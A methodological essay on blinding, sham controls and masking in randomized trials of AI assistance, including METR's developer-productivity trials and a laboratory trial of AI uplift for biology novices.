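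Because the control arm had a working chatbot, the trial measured what a language model adds to a scripted app. Active controls limit what other trials measure in the same way. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), the control arm used a language model with minimal instructions, and the other two arms used structured agents built to prepare patients for an appointment. The trial therefore measured the effect of the added structure, and had no arm in which patients prepared without AI.

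### When the sham does harm

A trial of AI against no AI would need a control assistant that appears helpful without helping. Researchers could make one by giving irrelevant answers or adding errors to real ones. Irrelevant text may be fairly harmless, since it left people's accuracy almost unchanged in the placebo explanation experiment described earlier. Wrong answers are riskier because people may act on them.

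Suppose people average 60 points with a chatbot and 45 with internet search alone, so the true uplift is 15 points. If a sham assistant misleads control participants and lowers their average to 38, the measured uplift will be 22. The extra 7 points come from harm to the control group. A more convincing sham can increase this error, since people follow advice they trust.

*The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. But its accuracy was 70.8% on the full set of practice data and 58.3% in the main task, where the researchers had deliberately reversed some of its predictions. They wanted to study people who follow an AI's advice too closely. Collins objects that the researchers had given participants good reason to trust the AI.

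Adding a third arm with internet search alone would help reveal such harm. In the example, the sham arm would score 38 and the search arm 45. The 7-point gap still wouldn't isolate the effect of bad answers, because people with the sham also believe they may have AI. If that belief raised their scores by 2 points, the bad answers must have lowered them by 9.

### Human work behind the same screen

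Researchers can blind a comparison without a sham AI by having people do the same task and hiding whether a person or the AI did it. He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, the heart-scan trial whose blinding indices appeared earlier. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 scans in their usual software. Each scan came with a first estimate of how well the heart was pumping, made by either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist who takes and measures such scans. The cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

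To keep the cardiologists' guesses about the source close to chance, He and colleagues had to limit the AI. It could have marked every heartbeat in a video, but the researchers showed only one because sonographers normally mark one. They also matched how often the AI and the sonographers used each of two measurement methods. The trial tested this restricted version, so hospitals that used the full version might see different results. Any researcher who slows a chatbot down or shortens its answers to match a control faces the same trade-off.

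The results also varied with what the cardiologists believed about the source of each estimate. When they were unsure, they adjusted the AI's estimates by 1.7 points less, on average, than the sonographers'. When they thought the source was the AI, the difference was only 0.2 points. Their beliefs may have changed how they edited, but a strange-looking estimate could equally have led them both to guess its source and to correct it.

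*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* reports even better blinding. Senior radiologists who received brain-scan readings from an AI or a junior colleague identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases and incorrectly in 24.9%, and said they were unsure in 48.3%. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed lists of diagnoses and orders for 80 patient visits. The lists came from two models and from the clinicians who had treated the patients, and the reviewers did not know which source had produced each list.

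In all three cases, the hidden source delivered finished work in a fixed format. A hidden source is harder to disguise in live conversation. Researchers in human-computer interaction often have a person play the part of the AI, in what they call the "Wizard of Oz" paradigm. Collins describes an experiment by Khadpe and colleagues in which human workers posed as chatbots, which the researchers introduced as modelled on anyone from a toddler to a trained professional. This design can hide the absence of AI during a short chat, but not for a whole day if the person needs ten minutes to write what a model produces in ten seconds. The control group also gets real help. If a hidden expert raises its score from 45 to 58 and the AI group scores 60, the trial will measure an uplift of 2 points, although the uplift over working alone is 15.

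### Different models behind one interface

Masking is most practical when every participant has a language model. The interface stays the same, software assigns the model, and researchers can truthfully tell participants that they will use an AI assistant without saying which model it is.

*Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models* (Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues, 2025) reports a masked comparison of two models on a busy hospital service. Neurosurgery staff could upload a scan with a one-line summary and ask for possible diagnoses. For each conversation, software randomly chose GPT-4o or CNS-Obsidian, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on neurosurgery journals. Staff started only 70 conversations in three months. They rated 58% of GPT-4o's first answers as helpful, compared with 41% of CNS-Obsidian's.

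Alyakin and colleagues conclude that their model was not inferior to GPT-4o because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). That inference is weak with so few conversations. The 95% interval runs from CNS-Obsidian being 6 percentage points better to GPT-4o being 40 points better. It is also uncertain whether the masking worked. Regular users could have learned to recognize GPT-4o by its longer lists of diagnoses and more conversational tone, and the listed outcomes don't include users' guesses about which model they had used.

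In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), economist Ali Merali had 300 professional translators work on short texts with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Translators finished 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. In a 2025 paper of the same title, Merali extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time they needed by about 8%.

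Merali's descriptions of these experiments don't mention hiding the models' names or asking participants which model they thought they had. The public part of the registration for the translation trial in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024) doesn't mention masking either. According to the registration, translators would get a new random assignment for each of five tasks, so one person could compare several models. They also practised with each model before using it, partly to learn how well it performed, so even without names, many could have started the real task with a good idea of whether their model was strong. The trials are strong evidence about what happens when people get better models, but they can't separate the effect of a model's quality from the effect of people's reactions to that quality.

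Masked comparisons of models also measure only the difference between models, while many readers want to know how much AI helps compared with working without it. In Merali's second experiment, access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81% over working without AI, while a year of progress cut working time by 8%. A masked trial of this year's model against last year's would detect only the second, smaller kind of effect. "No significant gain" would mean that the new model helped about as much as the old one, which might already help a great deal. If a developer tested each release only against the one before, five gains of 3 points could each be too small to detect and still add up to 15.

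Adding an open-label arm without AI solves this problem. Suppose the no-AI arm scores 45, and two masked arms score 60 with the old model and 63 with the new one. Masking protects the 3-point gain from the new model, and readers can see that the other 15 points of the 18-point total depend on an unblinded comparison.

An assistant can break the masking by revealing which model it is when asked, or by mentioning instructions that describe the experiment. In the trial reported in *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), an AI guide led 100 people through either the real treatment task or a control task. To prevent a related leak, the researchers did not tell the guide which group anyone was in, or even that there were groups. The consent form mentioned an intervention and an active control but described neither,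 so participants had little basis for guessing their group.

### How quickly people find out

Even with names hidden and formats matched, people can learn which assistant they have from how often it is right. Suppose a participant has either a real assistant that is right 90% of the time or a sham that is right 50% of the time. The participant knows these rates, initially considers the two equally likely, and can verify each answer, for instance by running code.

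A right answer is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to come from the real assistant as from the sham, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the real one by 1.8. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Someone who has the real assistant and verifies eight answers will find 7.2 right and 0.8 wrong on average. Starting from even odds, that gives:

1.8^7.2 × 0.2^0.8 ≈ 19

Odds of 19 to 1 mean the participant is 95% sure. Now suppose the sham is right 80% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and a wrong one by 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. After eight answers, the odds are about 1.3 to 1, and the participant knows almost nothing. It takes 80 answers, with 72 right and 8 wrong, to reach the same confidence:

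1.125^72 × 0.5^8 ≈ 19

In general, if the assistant someone has is right with probability p and the alternative with probability q, the number of answers they need is about:

n = ln 19 ÷ [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

| Accuracy of the sham | Answers needed by someone with the real assistant | Answers needed by someone with the sham |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 80 | 66 |
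| 85% | 270 | 241 |

People with the sham find out slightly sooner because a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one. Luck also affects how soon people can tell which assistant they have. If the real assistant's first eight answers are all right, the odds that it is not the 50% sham are 110 to 1, but if two of the eight are wrong, the odds are only 1.4 to 1.

Masking therefore lasts longest when the difference between the tools is small. Halving the gap in accuracy from 10 points to 5 more than triples the number of answers participants need to tell the tools apart. But a smaller difference also takes a larger sample to detect. If a sham is bad enough to produce a clear result in a small trial, participants could identify it within hours.

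Based on this calculation, short tasks would help because they give people fewer answers to check. Drawing a new assignment for each task, as Alyakin and colleagues did for each conversation, keeps evidence from carrying over between tasks, unless people learn to recognize a model's style. Participants also shouldn't talk to each other, because eight people who have each checked ten answers from the same assistant can pool evidence from 80 answers.

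The assumptions don't fit every trial. Many people don't verify answers or know what accuracy to expect, which prolongs the masking, while differences in speed and tone shorten it. In the Woebot trial, one version understood people's problems 98% of the time and the other 69%. By the formula above, a user who knew both rates would need to describe about ten problems to be 95% sure of having the generative version, or five to be as sure of having the other. Participants described between three and four on average, so even a difference this large can go unnoticed.

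### Crossing what people have with what they are told

The *balanced placebo design* randomizes both whether people have the treatment and whether the researchers tell them they have it. If people believe the researchers, this fills all four cells of the Y(z, b) table introduced earlier. In that invented example, people without AI scored 40 if they believed they didn't have it and 44 if they believed they did, while people with AI scored 50 and 60 respectively. Having AI adds 55 − 42 = 13 points, averaged over the two beliefs. Believing that one has AI adds 52 − 45 = 7 points, averaged over people with and without it. The interaction is 6 points, as before.

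Estimating the interaction requires a large sample. Kelly and colleagues note that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. Here the interaction is also less than half the size of the 13-point effect, so detecting it equally reliably would take about 19 times as many participants. Varying people's stated odds of having AI between 20% and 80% would take even more, about 50 times as many, but it doesn't require lying to anyone.

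The design suits single pieces of text, whose origin readers can't easily verify. In an experiment that Collins cites, Yin and colleagues showed people replies from a human or an AI, labelled as human or AI regardless of their true source. The AI's replies could make people feel heard, but less so when labelled as AI. Morabito and colleagues applied the same approach to comparisons between models, varying both the model and its description.

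For a day's work with a chatbot, two of the cells are hard to set up. Participants without AI who are told they have it need a convincing sham. Participants with AI who are told they don't have it need another explanation for a tool that answers any question in seconds. Researchers could present the answers as notes from an expert library, but that would probably rule out follow-up questions and so weaken the treatment in that cell. They should ask participants in every cell what they believed. If half of the participants in a cell didn't believe what they were told, the cell's average would combine results from people with different beliefs, and excluding the doubters would leave a group that was not randomly selected.

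### Deception, consent and debriefing

Researchers can sometimes mask participants without lying to them. A consent form can state that participants will use one of two assistants, that one may be less capable, and that the researchers will reveal which was which at the end. People who sign it agree not to know which assistant they are using during the trial. If researchers instead tell participants that a scripted program is an AI, the participants' consent is based on a false statement.

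Disciplines disagree about whether such deception is acceptable. According to Collins, experimental economists effectively ban it, psychologists allow it under ethical rules, and human-computer interaction researchers use it often. The economists' reasons are partly practical. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group. Deception in one study can also make people more suspicious in the next, which matters on online platforms where the same workers take part in many studies. If participants in AI trials learn to expect shams, even those with a real assistant may doubt it.

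Technically true wording is at best a partial solution to the problem of deceiving participants. Collins describes an experiment by Logg and colleagues in which people guessed someone's weight from a photo after receiving advice. Some heard that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were accurate, since the algorithm simply averaged those guesses. Collins doubts that the wording avoids deception, because most people would imagine a more sophisticated algorithm.

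In the trial planned in *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, some clinicians will see an AI's predictions under the label "Decision Support Tool", while the control clinicians won't be told that the AI exists. Patients will read that the study aims to improve influenza diagnosis, with no mention of AI. This conflicts with Kelly and colleagues' guideline that researchers should tell participants that AI is involved. There is a reasonable case for hiding the AI from clinicians, since their expectations could affect their decisions. The case is weaker for patients, who could be told that some doctors in the study use AI without being told whether theirs does.

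If researchers deceive participants, Kelly and colleagues require approval from an ethics board and a debriefing. They also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study, which may reduce disappointment if participants hear about the offer at the start. The debriefing should come after participants have guessed which group they were in. If they might talk to one another, it should also wait until the last participant has finished.

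Researchers who use a misleading sham must also correct its false answers, because participants may remember them. Someone who spent a day learning a laboratory procedure from deliberately faulty answers needs to know which ones were wrong, especially if they might try the procedure later. If a mistake could injure someone during the trial itself, the sham should leave participants free to work as they normally would.

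## Coding trials

A programmer who asks an AI to write code knows where the code came from, so coding trials are almost always open-label. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, a trial run by METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do. In that trial, AI made experienced programmers slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

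### The early-2025 trial

Sixteen developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects took part between February and June 2025. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The trial randomized tasks instead of people:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and split large ones into pieces of about two hours.
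2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually recorded the screen, and reported the time spent on each, including changes that a reviewer asked for.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was disallowed, they could use search engines but not generative AI. Developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't pick easier ones for either condition.

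They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time with AI is e^β − 1, which came to a 19% increase, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

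Including the forecast corrects for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks. The raw average actual times differed by 34%. Developers made their forecasts before they knew the condition, so that knowledge could not have biased the forecasts.

### What the developers believed

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In the trial, AI increased their time by an estimated 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, with average forecasts of 39% and 38% savings, respectively.

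The 19% figure also depends on self-reports, but these were reports of how long each task had taken, and screen recordings support them. Among tasks with recordings, the estimated slowdown was 25% using recording length and 24% using the developers' own figures. Developers therefore reported the time they had spent fairly accurately, but misjudged how long the AI tasks would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

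Someone who knows they had AI and believes it saves time can answer from that belief when asked how much it helped. The trial doesn't establish that the developers reached their 20% estimate this way. Some of them found work with AI less tiring and may have mistaken ease for speed. Either way, asking participants in an open-label trial how much AI helped is a poor substitute for comparing the two conditions.

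Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found a similar pattern across research on coding assistants. Findings on perceived effects were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings. This comparison is looser than METR's because it covers different people, tasks and measures of productivity.

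Developers' self-reports were wrong about AI's average effect but gave some indication of where it would help most. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for AI tasks and 0.59 for the others, and AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings.

The developers' optimism may also have slowed them down. They were free not to use the AI, so allowing it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. An employer would want to count this effect, since developers are also optimistic in their ordinary jobs. The employer would not want to count the effect of any extra AI use that occurred only because of the experiment.

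### Could knowing the condition explain the slowdown?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. Newman wrote that they had found evidence against bias from the lack of blinding. Newman's claim is too strong, because the unclear group includes several ways that developers' knowledge of the condition could have affected the results.

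*Overuse.* After the trial, developers chose one of three descriptions of their AI use. By Newman's count, those who said they had used AI as normal accounted for 70 of the 246 tasks, those who said they had experimented with it for 119, and those who said they had used it as much as possible for 57. So more than 70% of the tasks came from developers who said they had not used AI as they normally would.

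Newman reports that the "normal" users were slowed down less, though AI didn't speed them up either. Becker and colleagues describe the slowdown in their summary as similar for normal use and overuse. In their appendix on overuse, they write that the breakdown shows no clear effect, but their chart caption describes a greater slowdown among developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible. So the estimates do differ in the direction Newman describes, but the researchers don't consider the difference clear enough to support a conclusion. They are right to be cautious, because the trial had only 16 developers, split into three groups. Several developers also told the researchers that being in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI. Overuse could explain part of the slowdown, but the trial can't establish how much.

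If developers worked harder on the no-AI tasks out of rivalry with the AI (a John Henry effect), AI would look worse than it was. Newman argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and that no such change appeared. The evidence that no change appeared is weak. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out up to the first eight AI tasks that each developer completed, but they were checking whether developers got better at using AI, and any extra effort from rivalry would have been on the no-AI tasks. They also estimated the effect for each month, but the intervals for January and May were too wide to fit on the chart. Rivalry also need not fade, especially in someone who takes pride in their own project.

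The trial's design gives better reasons to doubt a large John Henry effect. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so no group was denied it throughout. METR paid developers by the hour with no bonus for speed, so rushing the no-AI tasks did not earn them more. But no measurement rules the effect out. METR asked developers to rate how much effort each task required, yet the paper's discussion of effort relies on interviews, in which developers gave mixed answers.

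Two other reactions would have made the measured slowdown smaller by making the no-AI tasks take longer. Developers might have been disappointed at losing AI, or they might have held back to please the researchers if they thought METR hoped to find a benefit. METR explained in its recruitment material that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research, which gave developers little reason to think it wanted to find a slowdown.

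In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers knew whether each task allowed AI when they chose what to work on next. If they saved the no-AI tasks for when they felt fresh, those tasks would have gone faster. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

Reviewers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, and at least one case looked accidental. Cheating would normally shrink a measured slowdown rather than create one. METR also removed one developer from the trial for widespread cheating, which protected the comparison but may have excluded someone unusually reliant on AI.

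*Dropout.* Developers promised to finish every task regardless of its condition. They failed to finish 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks, but developers with none of these unfinished tasks still showed a 21% slowdown. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, 11 because they proved too hard. They said these decisions had nothing to do with AI, and the researchers agreed after reviewing the tasks.

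The paper doesn't break down those 24 tasks by condition. If all of them had been no-AI tasks, the coin flips would have produced an almost even split of 142 AI tasks and 141 no-AI tasks. Chance alone would produce an imbalance as large as 136 to 110 about one time in ten, so this isn't evidence that they all were. But the published counts are still consistent with developers giving up on hard tasks more often when they lacked AI. That would exaggerate the slowdown, and the forecasts couldn't correct for it, because developers made them before discovering how hard the tasks were.

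The next table sorts the main checks by whether they address what developers knew.

| Check | Result | Does it test the effect of knowing the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' descriptions of their AI use | Less slowdown with normal use, but no clear difference | Yes, for overuse, but weakly |
| Leaving out early AI tasks | Similar slowdown | Hardly, because it tests learning |
| Screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% slowdown, against 24% | Only whether knowing distorted the reports |
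| AI use during no-AI tasks | 3 of 54 recordings | Only whether knowing led to cheating |
| Unfinished tasks | 7 without AI, 6 with it | Only whether knowing led people to quit |
| Developers who used similar code editors in both conditions | 24% slowdown | No |
| Other statistical models | Similar slowdown | No |

The checks make it unlikely that misreported times or cheating explain the slowdown. They provide much less evidence about whether knowing the condition changed how hard developers worked or how much they used AI.

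### Other ways to set the task

METR's main protection was to have the tasks defined before assigning conditions. Newman points out that in an earlier trial, which found a 26% increase in completed tasks, developers defined their tasks after learning whether they would have AI. A developer who knows they have AI might split the same work into more tasks, which would raise the count without any gain in productivity.

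Giving everyone the same task also keeps people from choosing different work, but they can still give up. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), developers wrote a simple web server with or without Copilot. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. Only 35 of the 45 people in the Copilot arm and 35 of the 50 in the control arm finished, so the comparison depends on who gave up after learning their arm.

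A third approach is to test everyone without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned something new, some with AI, and then all took a test without it. Those who had learned with AI scored 17% lower (p = 0.010) and had not finished the learning task significantly faster.

Neither group could use AI on the test, but knowing whether they had AI could still have affected how participants learned. Those with AI may have made less effort to understand the material because they could ask for the answer, and participants who delegated to the AI had the lowest scores. For a teacher deciding whether to allow AI in class, that reduced effort is part of AI's effect. The test could also have been more discouraging for people who had just lost access to AI, but this would matter less to the teacher.

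### The late-2025 trial

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025. By then, developers were increasingly using *agents* such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Developers again specified each task before random assignment, but METR paid them $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150.

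| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither interval excludes a slowdown. The change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the published intervals assuming the two estimates were independent). However, the ten people who came back were not a random sample of the original 16, so the change doesn't measure only the improvement in the tools.

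METR considers the new results an unreliable measure of how much AI helps, mainly because developers tried to avoid working without it. This caused one problem before assignment and another after it.

#### Tasks and people that never entered the trial

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably contributed too, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

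These developers did not yet know the assignment and were reacting to the 50% chance of a bad one, so allocation concealment can't help. The comparison remains fair for the tasks that entered the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight would take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and the other two would take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial can correctly measure a 10% saving on those tasks and still miss most of the hours AI would save the developer.

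This bias probably makes AI look less useful than it is, if developers can tell which tasks AI would help with most. The first trial suggests that they can to some extent. So does an outside analysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), which estimated a 12% saving on tasks where developers had forecast large savings, compared with 6% overall.

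#### Tasks that developers abandoned after assignment

Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. This is a more serious flaw in the comparison, because the two sets of tasks start out alike but become different when some developers leave more of their no-AI tasks unfinished.

In another invented example, each condition gets five easy tasks and five hard ones. Without AI, an easy task takes 1 hour and a hard one 5 hours, for an average of 3 hours. AI cuts every task by 20%, so the average with AI is 2.4 hours. If developers abandon three of the hard no-AI tasks, the remaining seven average 2.1 hours, and AI appears to make work 12% slower even though it speeds up every task.

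Adjusting for forecasts can fix much of this problem if developers knew in advance which tasks were hard, but not if they found out while working. Researchers could report how many tasks each condition had at the start and at the end, and how many hours developers spent on tasks before giving up. To account for tasks that never entered the trial, they would need a different record, such as a list of everything each developer worked on during those weeks, with a forecast for each item.

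METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on the time that AI saved these developers. That is a reasonable inference from the missing tasks, but other problems make the estimates harder to interpret. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others reported that the quality of the finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

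#### Possible redesigns

METR has proposed several changes, each of which addresses only part of the problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade more people to take part and finish. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks they don't want to do without AI, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but it would deter more people from joining, since they would risk losing AI completely. It would also require more participants to detect the same effect.

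None of these designs hides the condition. A masked comparison of two coding models would let everyone keep an AI, which should make people more willing to take part, but it would measure only the difference between the models.

### Evidence since the trials

The early-2025 slowdown was found among experts working on code they knew very well, with models that several newer generations have since replaced, so it does not describe current tools. Even before the second trial's problems became clear, Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers. By early 2026, METR believed that AI was probably helping developers more than a year earlier, but it had only weak evidence of how much. It has since turned to methods that don't require anyone to work without AI.

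METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of real work, covering 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff member spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

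No one had to give up AI, so no one had a reason to refuse or quit. But without a no-AI condition, the analysis relies on a model's guess of how long the work would have taken without AI. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model usually gave longer times. Staff also used AI for optional work they would otherwise have skipped, and saving ten hours on unimportant work is worth less than saving ten hours on ordinary work. METR therefore treats the factors as a rough upper bound. Epoch AI, a research group that also used language models to estimate time savings, describes its result as an upper bound too.

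The analysis revealed a possible weakness in METR's earlier trial, which was designed around one task at a time. The person with the highest savings factor had more than two agents running at once on average. If developers get much of their benefit from running agents in parallel, a trial like METR's could understate that benefit.

METR returned to self-reports, with more caution, in an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. Either way, what people had heard about AI could have influenced their answers, as it could in an open-label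 trial. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, it gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Counts of output avoid that problem but create others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Nobody randomly assigned the agents, so other changes at Anthropic could also have contributed to the increase.

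METR has also begun to study outcomes much broader than the time a developer takes to fix a bug. It has published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether language models had sped up discovery. Public records can be studied without asking anyone to work without AI, but there is no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI.

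## Biology trials and the blinding of graders

In METR's coding trials, developers reported how long their own work took. In biology trials, someone else or a machine usually scores what participants produce, so researchers can hide the assignment from graders, though not from participants. Two biology studies published in February 2026 compared beginners with AI to beginners with only the internet. One found a large benefit from AI and the other found no clear benefit.

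### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran its trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 76 people in the control arm could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Participants worked on five standard laboratory tasks without being taught how to do them. None of the tasks involved human pathogens.

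The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 4 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 in the control arm (6.6%) completed it. With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from a decrease of 10 percentage points in the completion rate to an increase of 7. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

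Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* pooled the results from all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, which the paper describes as a positive trend.

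### How the trial blinded everyone else

The trial hid the assignment from the investigators, the statistician, the analysts and all but two of the staff. It did so in six steps:

1. An independent statistician assigned all 153 people in a single batch, using a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance. Nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result, and recruiters had no later places to predict.
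2. The statistician uploaded the allocation table directly to the study's database, which hid it from staff.
3. Each participant had a secret random code for submitting samples, and a separate pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily activities. Knowing someone's pseudonym did not reveal which samples were theirs.
4. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples. They had no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data.
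5. The team mixed samples from both arms and tested them in batches, so that the time a sample arrived gave no clue to its arm.
6. The team wrote the analysis plan and code before learning the assignments. An independent committee of three, who also did not know them, decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis.

Mixing samples from the two arms was important because the arms worked in separate rooms. Without it, staff who received a tray from one room could have worked out that all its samples came from the same arm.

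Blinding the analysts made two changes to the plan easier to trust, because the researchers didn't know which arm would benefit. After the study ended, they lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach it realistically. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is less protected against bias, because the registered plan did not include it. However, the researchers chose among their models by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and that rule doesn't favour either arm.

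Because the arms worked in separate spaces, anyone who saw a chatbot on a screen would have known which arm everyone in that space was in. The paper reports no check of what staff had guessed. Unblinding would probably have had little effect on the scoring, because instruments measured most of the outcomes against fixed thresholds. Staff who knew the arms could have biased the results more by giving one arm extra help, but the rules barred them from giving technical instruction to anyone.

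Any bias among staff would also probably have favoured AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, respondents predicted that 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the control arm would complete the core sequence. Staff who shared those expectations and let them affect the scoring would have raised the AI arm's results, but the AI arm finished slightly behind.

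### What participants came to believe

All participants received four hours of training in AI use before being randomly assigned. This avoided training only one arm, but it also meant that control participants had just practised with a tool they were about to lose access to.

Between weeks two and eight, participants in the AI arm came to rate AI as less helpful, while control participants increasingly thought it would have helped them. The researchers attribute the change to the limits of AI rather than the difficulty of the tasks, because both arms reported similar effort and frustration. That explanation is reasonable for the AI arm, who had seen the models make mistakes, but it can't explain the change in the control arm, who had no AI to learn from. Control participants were struggling with hard tasks, and it is easy to believe that a missing tool would have solved the problem.

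A growing sense of missing out could have caused resentful demoralization in the control arm and exaggerated the benefit of AI. There is little sign that it did:

| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 64 of 77 | 64 of 76 |
| Average self-rated effort, week 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average self-rated effort, week 8 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Average self-rated frustration, week 8 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

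Participants rated effort only for the tasks they reported working on, so the ratings leave out anyone who had given up on a task. The researchers first surveyed participants' beliefs after everyone had learned which arm they were in, so the surveys can't show how the assignment changed what people expected.

The opposite reaction, a John Henry effect, could have hidden a real benefit. Effort ratings were similar in the two arms, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind too, but people in different arms may not mean the same thing by "effort".

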